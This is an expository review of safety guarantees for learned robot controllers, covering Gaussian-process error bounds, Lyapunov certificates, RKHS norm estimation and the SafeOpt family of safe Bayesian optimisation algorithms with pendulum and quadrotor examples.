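# Safety guarantees for learned controllers: from Gaussian-process control to deep reinforcement learning

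## Learned controllers and the parts of a safety guarantee

A controller is a rule that sets a machine's inputs, often many times a second, from measurements of what the machine is doing. Engineers traditionally derived such rules from equations of motion. A learned controller comes at least partly from data: recorded runs, simulation, or trial and error on the machine itself. Learning helps where the equations are incomplete, for instance when a robot carries a load of unknown mass, but it weakens the usual argument that the machine is safe, which rests on those equations. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) contrasts control theory, which starts from a model and gives guarantees for known operating conditions, with reinforcement learning, which starts from data and adapts more easily but lacks formal guarantees. Much research now aims for a controller that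 improves with data and a proof that it stays safe while doing so.

### A pendulum held upright

Take a rod with a weight at its upper end and a motor at its pivot. The *state* of this system is a pair of numbers, the angle θ by which the rod leans from upright and its angular speed ω. The *action* is the torque u that the motor applies. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, used this pendulum as their test case, with the equation

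m l² · dω/dt = m g l sin θ − λω + u

where m is the mass, l the length, g the strength of gravity and λ the friction. Gravity pulls harder the further the rod leans, and the motor has a maximum torque. A motor that can deliver half of m g l can hold the rod still at up to 30 degrees, and it needs a smaller lean than that if the rod is already moving outward. Past that limit the pendulum falls whatever the controller does.

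A computer acts in steps, so the *dynamics* can be written as x′ = f(x, u), where x is the current state, u is the action and x′ is the next state. A *policy* π picks the action from the state. Together they form the *closed loop*, x′ = f(x, π(x)). Safety is a property of this loop rather than of the policy alone, because each action changes the state from which the policy must act next. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that a policy can be robust at every step and still end in a violation, as small errors compound over a long run.

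Engineers usually know f only partly. Berkenkamp and colleagues split f into a rough model h, which comes from physics, and an unknown error g. In their experiment, h gave the pendulum too low a mass and no friction. The best policy for h pushed too weakly on the true pendulum and kept it upright only from a small range of states.

### Where learning can enter

The most direct use of data is to correct the dynamics model, and the standard tool for this in safe control is the *Gaussian process* (GP). A GP is a statistical model of an unknown function that returns two numbers at every input: a prediction and a standard deviation, which measures how uncertain the prediction is. For the pendulum, the input z is a state together with an action, and each component of the next state gets its own GP. The engineer begins by choosing a kernel, a formula for how closely the function's values at two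 inputs go together. The customary choice, as Scampicchio, Arcari and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control*, is

k(z₁, z₂) = s · exp(−‖z₁ − z₂‖² / 2η)

This is close to s for neighbouring inputs and falls towards zero as they move apart, at a rate that η sets. Before any data arrive, the model predicts h(z) with variance s everywhere. Suppose the pendulum then makes n moves, and let d list the n gaps between where it went and where h had placed it. Write K for the n-by-n matrix of kernel values among the measured inputs, κ(z) for the list of kernel values between z and each of them, ρ² for the variance of the measurement noise and I for the identity matrix. The updated prediction μ and variance σ² are

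μ(z) = h(z) + κ(z)ᵀ (K + ρ²I)⁻¹ d

σ²(z) = k(z, z) − κ(z)ᵀ (K + ρ²I)⁻¹ κ(z)

If s = 1 and ρ² = 0.01, a single measurement reduces the standard deviation at the measured input from 1 to about 0.1, while far away it stays at 1. The measured gaps d appear only in the first formula, so for a fixed kernel the model's uncertainty depends on where the data lie and not on the measured values. A badly chosen kernel can therefore produce a model that is confident and wrong.

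An algorithm can also learn the policy from data. In *reinforcement learning* (RL), it tries actions, records a numerical reward or cost, and shifts the policy towards actions that did better. In *deep* RL, the policy is a neural network, a function made of layers of simple units with adjustable weights. Brunke and colleagues note that many RL methods assume nothing about the dynamics and begin with random actions. Model-based methods first learn a model of the dynamics and then optimise the policy against it, while model-free methods improve the policy from experience without one.

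"GP control" usually means that a GP models the dynamics, and "deep RL" that the policy is a neural network, so one controller can be both. Berkenkamp and colleagues controlled their pendulum with a GP model of the dynamics and a policy network with two hidden layers of 32 units each. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran one algorithm with two kinds of dynamics model. They used GPs to swing up a simulated pendulum and a simulated pole on a cart, and a deep ensemble to drive a real remote-controlled race car. A deep ensemble is a set of neural networks whose disagreement serves as an estimate of uncertainty. Their safety theorem covers the GP version.

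Finally, learning can supply the *certificate*, a function of the state whose properties prove that the closed loop is safe.

### Invariant sets and Lyapunov functions

A set of states is *invariant* if the closed loop never leaves it once inside. A *region of attraction* is an invariant set from which the system also converges to its target state, which for the pendulum is upright and motionless. The region depends on both the policy and the machine, so a policy that uses little of a strong motor's torque may have a small region.

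A *Lyapunov function* lets us establish such a region by checking single steps instead of following every trajectory forever, which is impossible. It is a continuous function v of the state that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, like height above the bottom of a bowl. In the form of the decrease theorem that Berkenkamp and colleagues use, the set of all states with v(x) ≤ c, for a chosen height c, is a region of attraction if v(f(x, π(x))) < v(x) for every state in the set other than the target. Each step from such a state lowers v, so the state can never leave the set.

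Staying inside the rim does not guarantee convergence, which Bof, Carli and Schenato (2018) prove separately, by contradiction, in *Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems*. Suppose v levelled off above zero. The state would then remain in a closed and bounded region that excludes the target. The smallest drop in v per step over that region is greater than zero, so after enough steps v would fall below the height at which it supposedly levelled off. If v is only guaranteed not to increase, the system stays near its target but may not reach it.

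The pendulum has a Lyapunov function that one can write down. Let the motor push back in proportion to the lean, u = −pθ, with p larger than m g l. The motor then acts like a spring, and the total energy is

v = ½ m l² ω² + ½ p θ² − m g l (1 − cos θ)

In continuous time, friction drains this energy at the rate λω². The rate is zero whenever the rod is still, so the decrease is not strict. LaSalle's theorem, a refinement whose discrete-time form Bof and colleagues also give, handles this case because the rod cannot remain still anywhere except upright. The argument fails once pθ exceeds the motor's maximum torque. For the motor that delivers half of m g l, this happens at some angle below 29 degrees, so the certified set must stop short of that angle. States outside the set may also be safe, but this proof does not cover them.

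For most systems a suitable function is hard to find. Energy is a natural candidate for mechanical systems, and Berkenkamp and colleagues also use the value function from RL, which gives the total future cost from each state under the current policy. This total equals the cost of the present step plus the total from the next state onward, so the value function falls at each step by the cost of that step, which is positive away from the target. If the algorithm discounts future costs, as RL algorithms usually do, this decrease is no longer guaranteed and has to be checked.

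### How strong a guarantee is, and when it applies

"Safe" can mean different things in a theorem. Under a *worst-case* guarantee, the system respects its constraint at every step, for every disturbance the assumptions allow. A *high-probability* guarantee permits a violation with a small stated probability. An *expected-cost* guarantee limits only a run's total cost, averaged over many runs. If each fall of the pendulum adds 1 to the cost and the limit is 0.01, a policy that lets it fall once in a hundred runs meets the guarantee. Brunke and colleagues place this last kind at the lowest of their three safety levels, alongside methods that only penalise violations.

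Worst-case safety is sometimes impossible even with perfect knowledge of the system. *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Schiffer and Janson, 2024) notes that under Gaussian noise there is always some chance that the state will leave any bounded region, whatever the controller does. One can still limit the probability of leaving within T steps, for example by dividing the permitted probability among the steps. If the limit is 1% over 1,000 steps, an equal division allows a probability of 1 in 100,000 at each step.

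Guarantees also differ in what their probability refers to. In the analysis by Berkenkamp and colleagues, no random force acts on the system, and the randomness comes from the noisy measurements from which the GP learns. With probability at least 1 − δ, the model's error estimates are right everywhere, and in that case the system never leaves its certified region. Vignola and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the expected cost stays within its limit in every episode of learning. Because this limit applies to the expected cost, the actual cost of a single episode may still exceed it, which a reader who sees only "high probability" could easily miss.

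Guarantees also differ in when they apply. Some cover only the finished policy. The verification methods that Marzari and colleagues survey, for example, check a trained network for unsafe behaviour before deployment. Other guarantees cover every policy the system runs while learning, which a robot needs if it is to learn on its own hardware. Many algorithms for constrained decision processes (RL problems with a limit on expected cost) become safe only once they have converged. One way around this is to train in simulation, where falls do no damage. But *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) warns that a policy can do well in simulation by exploiting the simulator's errors, so a proof about the simulated pendulum need not hold for the real one.

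### The four parts of a guarantee

A proof that a controller stays safe while it learns its own dynamics needs an error bound, a certificate, a check over all states and a safe starting point.

The *error bound* is a band around the model's predictions that contains the true dynamics at every state and action, with a stated probability. For a GP, the band extends β standard deviations either side of the mean, where β depends on a limit on the true function's RKHS norm, a measure of its irregularity. Predictions without a band are not enough to ensure safety. In two simulated tasks, Vignola and colleagues' method, which imposes the safety constraint on many sampled versions of the dynamics, satisfied the constraint throughout training. A version that imposed it only on the GP's mean prediction violated it in both tasks.

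The *certificate* turns knowledge about one step into a statement about all future steps. If v changes by at most L per unit of change in the state (L is its Lipschitz constant), then the uncertain model satisfies the decrease condition wherever

v(μ(x, π(x))) + L β σ(x, π(x)) < v(x)

The inequality means that even the worst next state the error bound allows must lie lower than the current one. It fails where the model is very uncertain, so the certified region ends there until more data arrive.

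This inequality has to hold at each of the infinitely many states in the region, and test runs cover only some of them. The *check over all states* must therefore extend results from finitely many points to all the states in between. Berkenkamp and colleagues do this with a grid and an extra safety margin for the gaps. With 100 points along each axis, the grid has 10,000 points for the pendulum's two state variables, but it would have 10⁹⁰ for the race car's 45-number observation.

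A guarantee also needs a *safe starting point*, because the system must act in order to learn and so needs an acceptable way of acting before it has learned anything. Berkenkamp and colleagues assume an initial policy that stabilises the system in some small set of states. This assumption is often realistic because rough models tend to be accurate near the target. The theory of Bof and colleagues supports it. If the linear approximation of the closed loop at the target is stable, then so is the true system nearby, and a quadratic Lyapunov function certifies a neighbourhood. In the pendulum experiment, the certified region grew from such a set over 50 data points. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) compares the assumption to a familiar one in model predictive control, which plans a short sequence of actions afresh at each step and needs a known safe set for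 every plan to end in.

A safety proof for a finished policy with known dynamics needs neither an error bound nor a safe policy to start learning from, but a proof for unknown dynamics needs prior assumptions. Schiffer and Janson show why with a very simple system, x′ = ax + bu + noise, where the numbers a and b are unknown and x must stay between two limits. If x is not zero, then for any action u, some values of a and b would put the next state far outside the limits, and the controller has no data to rule out those values before its first action. Schiffer and Janson therefore assume known ranges for a and b and a known controller that is safe at the outset. If the ranges are too wide, no controller is safe for every system within them. As far as they know, nobody has worked out exactly how much prior information is necessary.

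Guarantees for nonlinear systems also require assumptions about smoothness. Berkenkamp and colleagues argue that if the dynamics could jump, a slight change of policy might lead to drastically different behaviour, and measurements at safe states would give no information about states the system has not yet visited. *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (2025) traces the need for assumptions to the No-Free-Lunch theorem, according to which learning is possible only under prior assumptions. It likewise requires at least one control that is known to be safe.

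Vignola and colleagues combine the smoothness assumption and the safe start. They assume a prior model, a number B that limits how far the true dynamics can depart from it, and at least one policy that satisfies the cost limit, with some margin, for every system within that distance. The prior model may come from a simulator or old data; for the race car it came from recorded drives. The guarantee then depends on B. If the real car differs from the prior model by more than B allows, its dynamics may lie outside the set for which the first policy was safe.

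## How a Gaussian process bounds its own error

A GP returns a standard deviation at every input, but this alone does not bound the model's error. The rule that the truth lies within two standard deviations of the prediction about 95% of the time assumes that the true function is a random draw from the GP, whereas the dynamics of a pendulum are unknown but fixed. The rule also applies to only one input at a time, and a controller relies on the model at every state it passes through.

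Write g for one component of the gap between the true dynamics and the physics-based model, μ for the GP's prediction of that gap and σ for the standard deviation. As Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) explain in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, safe learning needs a confidence multiplier β for which

|g(z) − μ(z)| ≤ β σ(z)

at every input z and after every measurement, with probability at least 1 − δ. The probability refers only to the measurement noise. The multiplier has to cover two sources of error: the behaviour of g between the measured inputs, and the noise in the measurements.

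### What the norm limit contributes

Every kernel comes with a set of functions, its *reproducing kernel Hilbert space* (RKHS). The simplest members are weighted sums of kernel bumps,

g(z) = a₁ k(z, c₁) + … + aₘ k(z, cₘ)

with centres c and weights a, and all other members are limits of such sums. The RKHS norm of a sum follows from

‖g‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ aⱼ k(cᵢ, cⱼ)

If the kernel has height s = 1, a single bump with weight 3 has norm 3. The norm becomes large when a function changes quickly on the scale of the kernel. If the kernel value between two inputs is 0.9, a function can equal 1 at both with a norm of only 1.03, but a function that equals 1 at one and −1 at the other has a norm of at least 4.5. For closer inputs, with a kernel value of 0.99, that second function has a norm of at least 14.

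Suppose the measurements have no noise. The GP's prediction μ is then the function of smallest norm that passes through all the data. The error g − μ is zero at every measured input, and its norm is no larger than that of g. In *Maximum effective dimension and information gain*, Janz, Akhavan and Tsybakov (2026) use the fact that the standard deviation σ(z) is the largest value that a function of norm 1 can reach at z if it is zero at all the measured inputs. So if the norm of g is at most B, the error at z is at most B σ(z). This bound holds with certainty at every input at once. In *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026) note that error bounds of this kind are in general sharp, meaning that the same information could not give much narrower ones.

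### What noise adds

The prediction μ is a weighted sum of the measurements, so noise in the measurements shifts it. At one input chosen in advance, the shift would rarely exceed two or three standard deviations if the GP assumes the right noise level. But the band has to hold at all inputs at once, and the algorithm usually chooses its next measurement based on earlier noisy results. Noise can also distort the model in more ways when the data can change it in more independent ways.

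*Information gain* measures this. For n measured inputs with kernel matrix K and noise variance ρ², it is

½ ln det(I + K/ρ²)

With s = 1 and ρ² = 0.01, one measurement gives a gain of 2.3. A second measurement at the same input adds only 0.3, whereas one far away adds another 2.3. The symbol γ stands for the largest gain that n measurements could produce over all choices of inputs.

The most common error bound in this field, which Chowdhury and Gopalan proved in 2017, combines the two sources of error:

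β = B + R √(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)))

R describes the size of the noise. It is the standard deviation for normally distributed noise, and if the noise never exceeds some limit, R can be that limit. The theorem applies to a GP with an assumed noise variance of at least 1. Strictly, γ is the maximum gain before the latest measurement.

If B = 10, γ = 20, δ = 0.01 and R = 1, then ln(1/δ) is 4.6, the bracket is 25.6, and the square root of twice that is 7.2, so β is about 17.2. In practice, people usually set β to 2. Where the standard deviation is 0.1, the proven band extends 1.7 on either side of the prediction, and the usual one extends 0.2. Narrowing the proven band to the usual width at a given input would need a standard deviation 8.6 times smaller, and therefore about 74 times as many measurements there, even if β stayed the same.

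The failure probability δ has little effect on β. Lowering δ from 1% to 0.01% raises β only from 17.2 to 17.8, while doubling B instead raises it to 27.2. A system with several outputs can therefore divide δ among them with little increase in β. Allowing 0.5% for each of the pendulum's two state variables raises β by less than 0.1.

Because γ refers to the most informative placement of the measurements, it can be hard to compute and makes the band wider than the actual data require. Fiedler and colleagues replace it with the kernel matrix of the measurements that the algorithm really took. From results in Abbasi-Yadkori's doctoral thesis of 2013 they obtain

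β = B + (R/ρ) √(2 ln(det(I + K/ρ²)^½ / δ))

or, with the logarithm written out,

β = B + (R/ρ) √(ln det(I + K/ρ²) + 2 ln(1/δ))

A computer can evaluate this after every measurement. For example, with one measurement, B = 10, s = 1, R = ρ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the noise term is √(4.6 + 9.2) = 3.7, so β is 13.7.

A valid bound can still be too wide for good control. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026) compares three valid bounds in a simulated safe-control task with δ = 0.001. The controller that used Abbasi-Yadkori's bound had the lowest success rate of the three.

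### How information gain grows with dimension

The pendulum's GP has three inputs: angle, speed and torque. For n measurements of a function with d inputs, Janz and colleagues prove how γ grows for two common kernels, up to constant factors:

- for the squared exponential kernel, the customary choice from the previous section, as (ln n)ᵈ⁺¹ / (ln ln n)ᵈ
- for the Matérn kernel, which allows rougher functions and has a smoothness setting ν, as n to the power d/(2ν + d)

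These rates settle how fast γ can grow in the worst case. *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (2009) gave the first such limits, but for the Matérn kernel with ν = 5/2 and three inputs, its exponent was 0.71, well above the true value of 0.375.

The Matérn rate depends strongly on dimension. With ν = 5/2, ten times as much data multiplies γ by 2.4 for three input dimensions and by 7.9 for 45, the length of the race car's observation. Suppose the noise term dominates β and a single point is measured repeatedly. Ten times as much data there cuts the standard deviation σ to about a third. With three dimensions the band still shrinks by about half, but with 45 it shrinks by only 11%, because β grows almost as fast as σ falls. The determinant formula reduces this effect when the actual data carry less information than the worst case. But some dependence on information gain is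 unavoidable in general, according to a 2023 proof by Lattimore that Janz and colleagues cite.

For the squared exponential kernel, d appears only as a power of a logarithm, and the 2009 paper concluded that smoothness effectively combats the curse of dimensionality, which is true for very large n. The formula gives a γ that roughly doubles for three inputs when the number of measurements rises from 1,000 to 10,000. For 45 inputs, γ would grow a thousandfold, which is impossible because ten times as many measurements can give at most ten times the information. In high dimension, the favourable rate therefore applies only to data sets far larger than any a robot could collect.

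### The shortcut and its cost

Valid multipliers are so large that people who build these systems often do not use them. Fiedler and colleagues studied SafeOpt, an algorithm that tunes a controller by trying only settings that its error bound shows to be safe. Its GP models how performance depends on the controller's settings, rather than modeling the dynamics, but the error band is built the same way. Published implementations set β to 2, 3 or 4. As far as Fiedler and colleagues knew, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants had relied on a heuristic of this kind. The safety theorem does not apply when β is chosen this way.

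To find out whether this matters, they generated 100 random functions of one variable, each with an RKHS norm of exactly 10. For each function they drew 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements, fitted a GP with the correct kernel and checked whether the band with β = 2 contained the whole function. On average, the band missed part of the function for 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets. The standard deviation across functions was 3,882, so the failure rate varied widely from one function to another.

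The test was hard in that all the measurements came from inputs between 0 and 1, while the check covered inputs from −2 to 2. Far from the data, σ is close to 1 and the band extends only 2 on either side of zero, although a function of norm 10 can reach 10. But the error bound is meant to hold there too, and an exploring algorithm works at the edge of its data.

A failed band does not always lead to an unsafe action, so Fiedler and colleagues also ran SafeOpt. They placed the safety limit slightly below the function's average value and started each run from a safe input. With β = 2, SafeOpt broke the limit in an average of 3.95% of runs across 100 functions, and in 2,862 of 10,000 runs on the worst function. The table compares the shortcut with the determinant formula at δ = 0.01, using three values of B. Final performance is the distance from the safety limit to the value at the best setting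 found, divided by the distance from the limit to the true optimum.

| Multiplier | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that never began exploring | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Formula, B = 2.5 (too small) | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| Formula, B = 10 (correct) | 0 | 0 | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| Formula, B = 20 (too large) | 0 | 0 | 68.34% | 76.69% |

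With δ = 0.01, the theorem allows failures in at most 1% of runs for each function. With B = 2.5, the average failure rate looks acceptable by that standard, but on the worst function the algorithm failed 13 times as often as allowed. The correct B eliminated the violations, but nearly a third of the runs never started exploring. Doubling B for extra safety raised that share to more than two thirds. A user whose robot won't explore has good reason to reduce β until it does, which voids the guarantee.

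### Why engineering knowledge does not supply B

The results in the table depend on knowing the correct B. Fiedler and colleagues knew it in these experiments because they had built the functions themselves. For a real machine, an engineer would have to quantify how irregular an unknown function is relative to a particular kernel.

A function's norm has no fixed physical meaning because it depends on the kernel. Wenzel and colleagues list the norms of simple functions under three Matérn kernels of increasing smoothness. For sin(2πx) between −1 and 1, the norm is about 4.5, 21 or 65, depending on the kernel. For |x|, which has a kink at zero, it is 1.5 under the roughest kernel and infinite under the other two. By contrast, the steepest slope of sin(2πx) is 2π regardless of the kernel.

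Fiedler and colleagues searched the known mathematical descriptions of the norm for one that could help them bound it. For many kernels, the norm is a weighted sum over the frequencies in the function, with heavier weights on higher frequencies. This description gives a good intuition, but they found no case of practical interest in which anyone had used it to turn realistic prior knowledge into an upper limit. In a shorter paper for control engineers, *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) conclude that established engineering knowledge cannot at present supply a reliable B.

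Measurements alone cannot provide an upper bound on the function's norm either. The smallest norm among functions that fit the data is only a lower bound on the true norm, because the true function might have a narrow spike between two measured inputs. More data can raise this lower bound, but no finite number of points rules out such a spike.

The bound also assumes that the function belongs to the kernel's RKHS. Fiedler and colleagues consider this assumption harmless for the choice of a broad kernel type, but much more delicate once the length scale is fixed. When they gave the GP a length scale four times too long, SafeOpt broke the safety limit again, even with the valid formula and the true norm. Many applications adjust the length scale as data come in, and the theory for that is only starting to appear.

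Recent work has improved other parts of the bound, but the bound still depends on B. In *Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise*, Lahr, Scampicchio and colleagues (2026) derive a tight band that covers several outputs together and holds with certainty when the noise is bounded, but the function must still lie in an RKHS. *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (2026) gives a bound for a GP approximation meant for predictive control. This bound still needs an upper limit on the norm, and the paper describes the difficulty of finding one as well known. Vignola and colleagues also take B as given.

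A GP safety theorem therefore guarantees that the system stays safe with the stated probability only if the norm of the unknown function is at most B, the kernel is right and the noise is as assumed. The mathematics is sound, but a user of a real machine usually cannot check the bound on the norm. Researchers have tried several ways to avoid assuming this bound, but each requires another assumption instead.

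### Safety from a slope limit

Fiedler and colleagues propose to take the GP out of the safety argument. Their algorithm, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), needs two numbers: a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how steeply the function can change, and a limit E on the size of the noise. If a measurement at setting x₁ returned y, the true value at any other setting x is at least

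y − E − L · (distance from x₁ to x)

The algorithm treats a setting x as safe if a measurement at another setting, minus E and minus L times the distance between the two settings, is above the safety limit. This works because noise can have raised the measurement by at most E, and the function can have fallen by at most L times the distance. For example, if the limit is 3, the measurement was 5, E is 0.2 and L is 2, then every setting less than 0.9 away is safe.

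This guarantee holds with certainty, for any kernel and any β. The GP still helps choose which safe setting to try next, so a poor model can waste trials but cannot make them unsafe. In the same experiments, LoSBO with β = 2 never broke the limit, failed to start in 0.018% of runs and reached a final performance of 90.9%, better than SafeOpt with the correct norm. Fiedler and colleagues have not proved that it always finds good settings, and they suspect it would fail to explore on some unusual functions.

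The comparison favours LoSBO in one way. Fiedler and colleagues computed L from the true function and added 10%, which nobody can do with a real machine. In their 2025 paper, they suggest using physical knowledge or detailed simulation to find L. In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) object that L is usually unknown too and about as hard to estimate as the norm. Fiedler and colleagues recognise that estimating L from trials on the machine would be circular, because those trials would already have to be safe. They argue for L because engineers can at least interpret it. L limits how fast performance changes with a setting, so engineers can use physics to reason about it, and control engineers have long worked with such limits.

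### Treating the true function as random

Another way to avoid B is to assume that the true function is a random sample from the GP. Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche did this in 2019 and, according to Fiedler and colleagues, combined a grid over the input space with Lipschitz bounds that hold with high probability.

If the function really is a draw from the GP, the chance that it lies more than t standard deviations from the prediction at a given input is at most e^(−t²/2). Setting t = √(2 ln(M/δ)) is therefore enough to cover M grid points with total failure probability δ. With 10,000 points, as in the pendulum grid of the previous section, and δ = 0.01, t is 5.3. The Lipschitz bounds then extend the result to the inputs between grid points, with a small extra margin. This calculation doesn't use B or γ, and the band is less than a third as wide as with β = 17.2.

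But the probability is now taken over a population of possible functions, and the machine at hand is treated as one random member. The guarantee therefore depends on how well the kernel describes that population. If real pendulums have sharper friction effects than typical draws from the GP, the 1% figure is wrong by an unknown amount. Fiedler and colleagues reject this approach for SafeOpt, arguing that a single machine has fixed behaviour and only the noise is random.

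### Estimating the norm from data

Tokmak and his co-authors keep the RKHS bound and try to learn B as measurements come in. Their first algorithm, from *PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024), generates many random functions that agree with the measurements up to noise. It sets B to the average of their norms plus a margin that accounts for the finite number of functions. B is then large enough with high probability, provided that the average norm over infinitely many such functions is at least the true norm.

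With few measurements, the random functions vary widely and B is conservative. In toy examples with a true norm of 1, the algorithm required B to be at least 5.71 after five measurements, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50.

The condition on the average is an assumption about an unknown function. According to the paper, it fails when the true norm is very large, there are few data and the user has allowed only small random weights, because the random functions are then too smooth. In one test close to this situation, the true norm was 2, and both SafeOpt and PACSBO started from settings that made the function seem much smoother. SafeOpt, with B fixed at 0.4, tried unsafe inputs, while PACSBO corrected its estimate and stayed safe. However, PACSBO also uses a neural network to predict the norm from the data so far, and with such small random weights its safety can depend on that prediction rather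 than on the proof. On a real Furuta pendulum, a rod balanced on a rotating arm, PACSBO tried 15 settings of the balancing controller without a failure.

The 2025 algorithm instead assumes that the norm of the true function behaves like one more random draw from the same source as the norms of the generated functions. B can then be one of the largest of 1,000 generated norms, and Tokmak and colleagues prove that the whole algorithm is safe, which the 2024 paper had not done. In their experiments, they allowed a 10% chance of underestimating the norm and a 1% chance that the band fails for other reasons. The theorem then guarantees a safe run with probability 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%, and this guarantee holds with 99% confidence. It is much weaker than SafeOpt's 99% guarantee, which requires knowing B.

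In a test on 200 functions, the estimate fell below the true norm only twice. The test functions were random sums of kernel bumps, like the functions the algorithm generates, so the result shows that the method works when its assumption is roughly true. It provides little evidence of how the method would perform on a real machine. The paper acknowledges that the assumption amounts to a prior belief about the function, which makes the approach essentially Bayesian.

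Tokmak and colleagues also estimate the norm separately on small regions around the measurements, because a controller's performance can change abruptly where it becomes unstable. For example, the system x′ = ax, where x′ is the next state, converges to zero if a = 0.9999 and diverges if a = 1.0001, so a function that covers both cases has a huge norm. Using that norm makes the algorithm needlessly cautious if it never leaves the stable region.

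With this local version they tuned neural network policies in six simulated tasks, from a pole on a cart to a four-legged robot. They trained each policy by deep RL, altered the simulator, for example by adding wind, and then adjusted one constant added to each action. Safety meant keeping the reward of every trial above a limit, and the algorithm did this in all six tasks. The GP method could handle a deep policy because it only had to model the reward as a function of one to eight numbers, not the network or the dynamics.

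Wenzel and colleagues' approach does not use random functions. As a function is sampled more densely, the norm of the best fit rises towards the true norm, and recent theory gives the rate for certain kernels. Their algorithms fit a curve to this rise and extrapolate it. They tested one algorithm, designed to give an upper bound, on 16 cases where the true norm was known. Its result was above the true norm in 14 cases, equal to it to five decimal places in one, and below it by less than 0.01% in the other. The theory is exact only in the limit of infinitely dense data, so with finite data the result is an estimate.

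It also needs noise-free measurements, freedom to sample anywhere and a dense grid of up to 513 points for one input and 6,561 for two. An unknown robot meets none of these conditions. These conditions can hold when the function is a known controller that is too slow to run in real time and needs a fast replacement, since an engineer can compute its output offline at any state. Wenzel and colleagues tested this case on a predictive controller for a chemical reactor with two state variables. The error bound from their estimated norm held at all 10,000 points they checked.

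All these methods are still meant to avoid every unsafe trial. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) presents a method that requires no assumption about how smooth the constraint function is, but allows a chosen fraction of trials to be unsafe.

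## Learning without leaving the safe region

An error bound limits how wrong a model can be about one step or one run. An algorithm that learns on a real machine also needs a rule for choosing its next experiment, and the data so far must show that the experiment is safe. Three designs supply such a rule, and all assume that β is valid. SafeOpt applies the error bound to the settings of a controller, a method from 2017 applies it to the states of the system, and one from 2018 applies it to planned paths. This choice largely determines how well each design copes with bigger systems and with neural network policies.

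### Tuning a few settings

SafeOpt (2015) treats each complete run of the machine as one measurement. Let a be the list of settings in use, for example two feedback gains. A run gives a noisy value of the performance f(a). *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) describes a version in which each run also gives the values of one or more safety functions g(a), each of which must stay at or above zero. If a robot must not hit a wall, g(a) can be its smallest distance from the wall during the run. A GP models each of these functions, and the error bound turns the GP into lower and upper limits on the function at every setting, including untried ones.

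The algorithm starts from at least one setting that is known to be safe and then repeats four steps:

1. It updates the *safe set*. A new setting a′ joins if, for every safety function, some setting a already in the set has a lower limit of at least L times the distance from a to a′. L is the Lipschitz constant of the safety function.
2. It finds the *maximisers*, the safe settings whose upper limit on performance is no worse than the best lower limit. Any of these could turn out to be the best setting.
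3. It finds the *expanders*, the safe settings that could enlarge the safe set. For each candidate, the algorithm supposes that a measurement of a safety function came out at its upper limit and counts the settings that could then join.
4. It runs the machine with the maximiser or expander whose band is widest, and updates the GPs.

The first step uses a slope limit as LoSBO does, but starts from the GP's lower limit instead of a measurement. The third step saves experiments, because an algorithm that always measured the most uncertain safe setting would learn the whole function, including parts that are neither promising nor close to the edge of the safe set.

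If the bands contain the true functions, every setting added to the safe set is safe, so with probability at least 1 − δ no run breaks a constraint. The theorem also guarantees that after a finite number of runs the algorithm will have found a setting within ε of the best one it can reach through safe settings. This second guarantee is very weak in practice, because the required number of runs grows with the number of reachable settings. With 10,000 reachable settings, a noise level of 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives more than a million runs.

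In practice SafeOpt can be much faster. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig tested it on a small quadrotor, a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, using overhead cameras to measure its position. They dropped the Lipschitz constant and treated a setting as safe whenever its own lower confidence limits were at or above zero. They prove that this version is also safe, but can no longer prove that it explores everything within reach. They also set the confidence multiplier to 2, so the theorem does not strictly cover their flights.

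In the first experiment, the algorithm tuned the two gains of a linear controller that had to move the quadrotor by one metre. Each run lasted five seconds and counted as safe if the quadrotor did not perform much worse than with the initial gains. The search range deliberately included gains that would certainly have caused a crash. After 30 runs, none of them unsafe, the algorithm had mapped the safe range and replaced a sluggish controller with a fast, smooth one.

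The second experiment tuned the time constant and damping ratio of a nonlinear controller to keep the tracking error small. Safety was at first defined by this performance measure alone, and the algorithm moved to ever shorter time constants, which make the quadrotor follow its target aggressively but also amplify sensor noise. The quadrotor crashed, and the researchers stopped the experiment. No error bound could have prevented the crash, because the guarantee covers only the safety functions that the engineer specifies. The researchers then added a second safety function that limited the angular velocity to 0.5 radians per second, because fast rotation is a sign of oscillation. With this limit, the algorithm stopped expanding the safe region before it reached dangerous settings.

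In a further test the quadrotor flew in a circle. The GP received the flying speed as an additional input, so data from slow flights also informed its predictions for faster ones. This let the researchers raise the speed from 1 to 1.8 metres per second while staying within the limits on tracking error and angular velocity.

SafeOpt does not model the dynamics, so a complicated machine does not in itself make the search harder. The quadrotor's state has twelve variables (three each for position, velocity, orientation and angular velocity), and its manufacturer's on-board controller was a black box, but SafeOpt only had to learn how two settings affected the outcome of a run.

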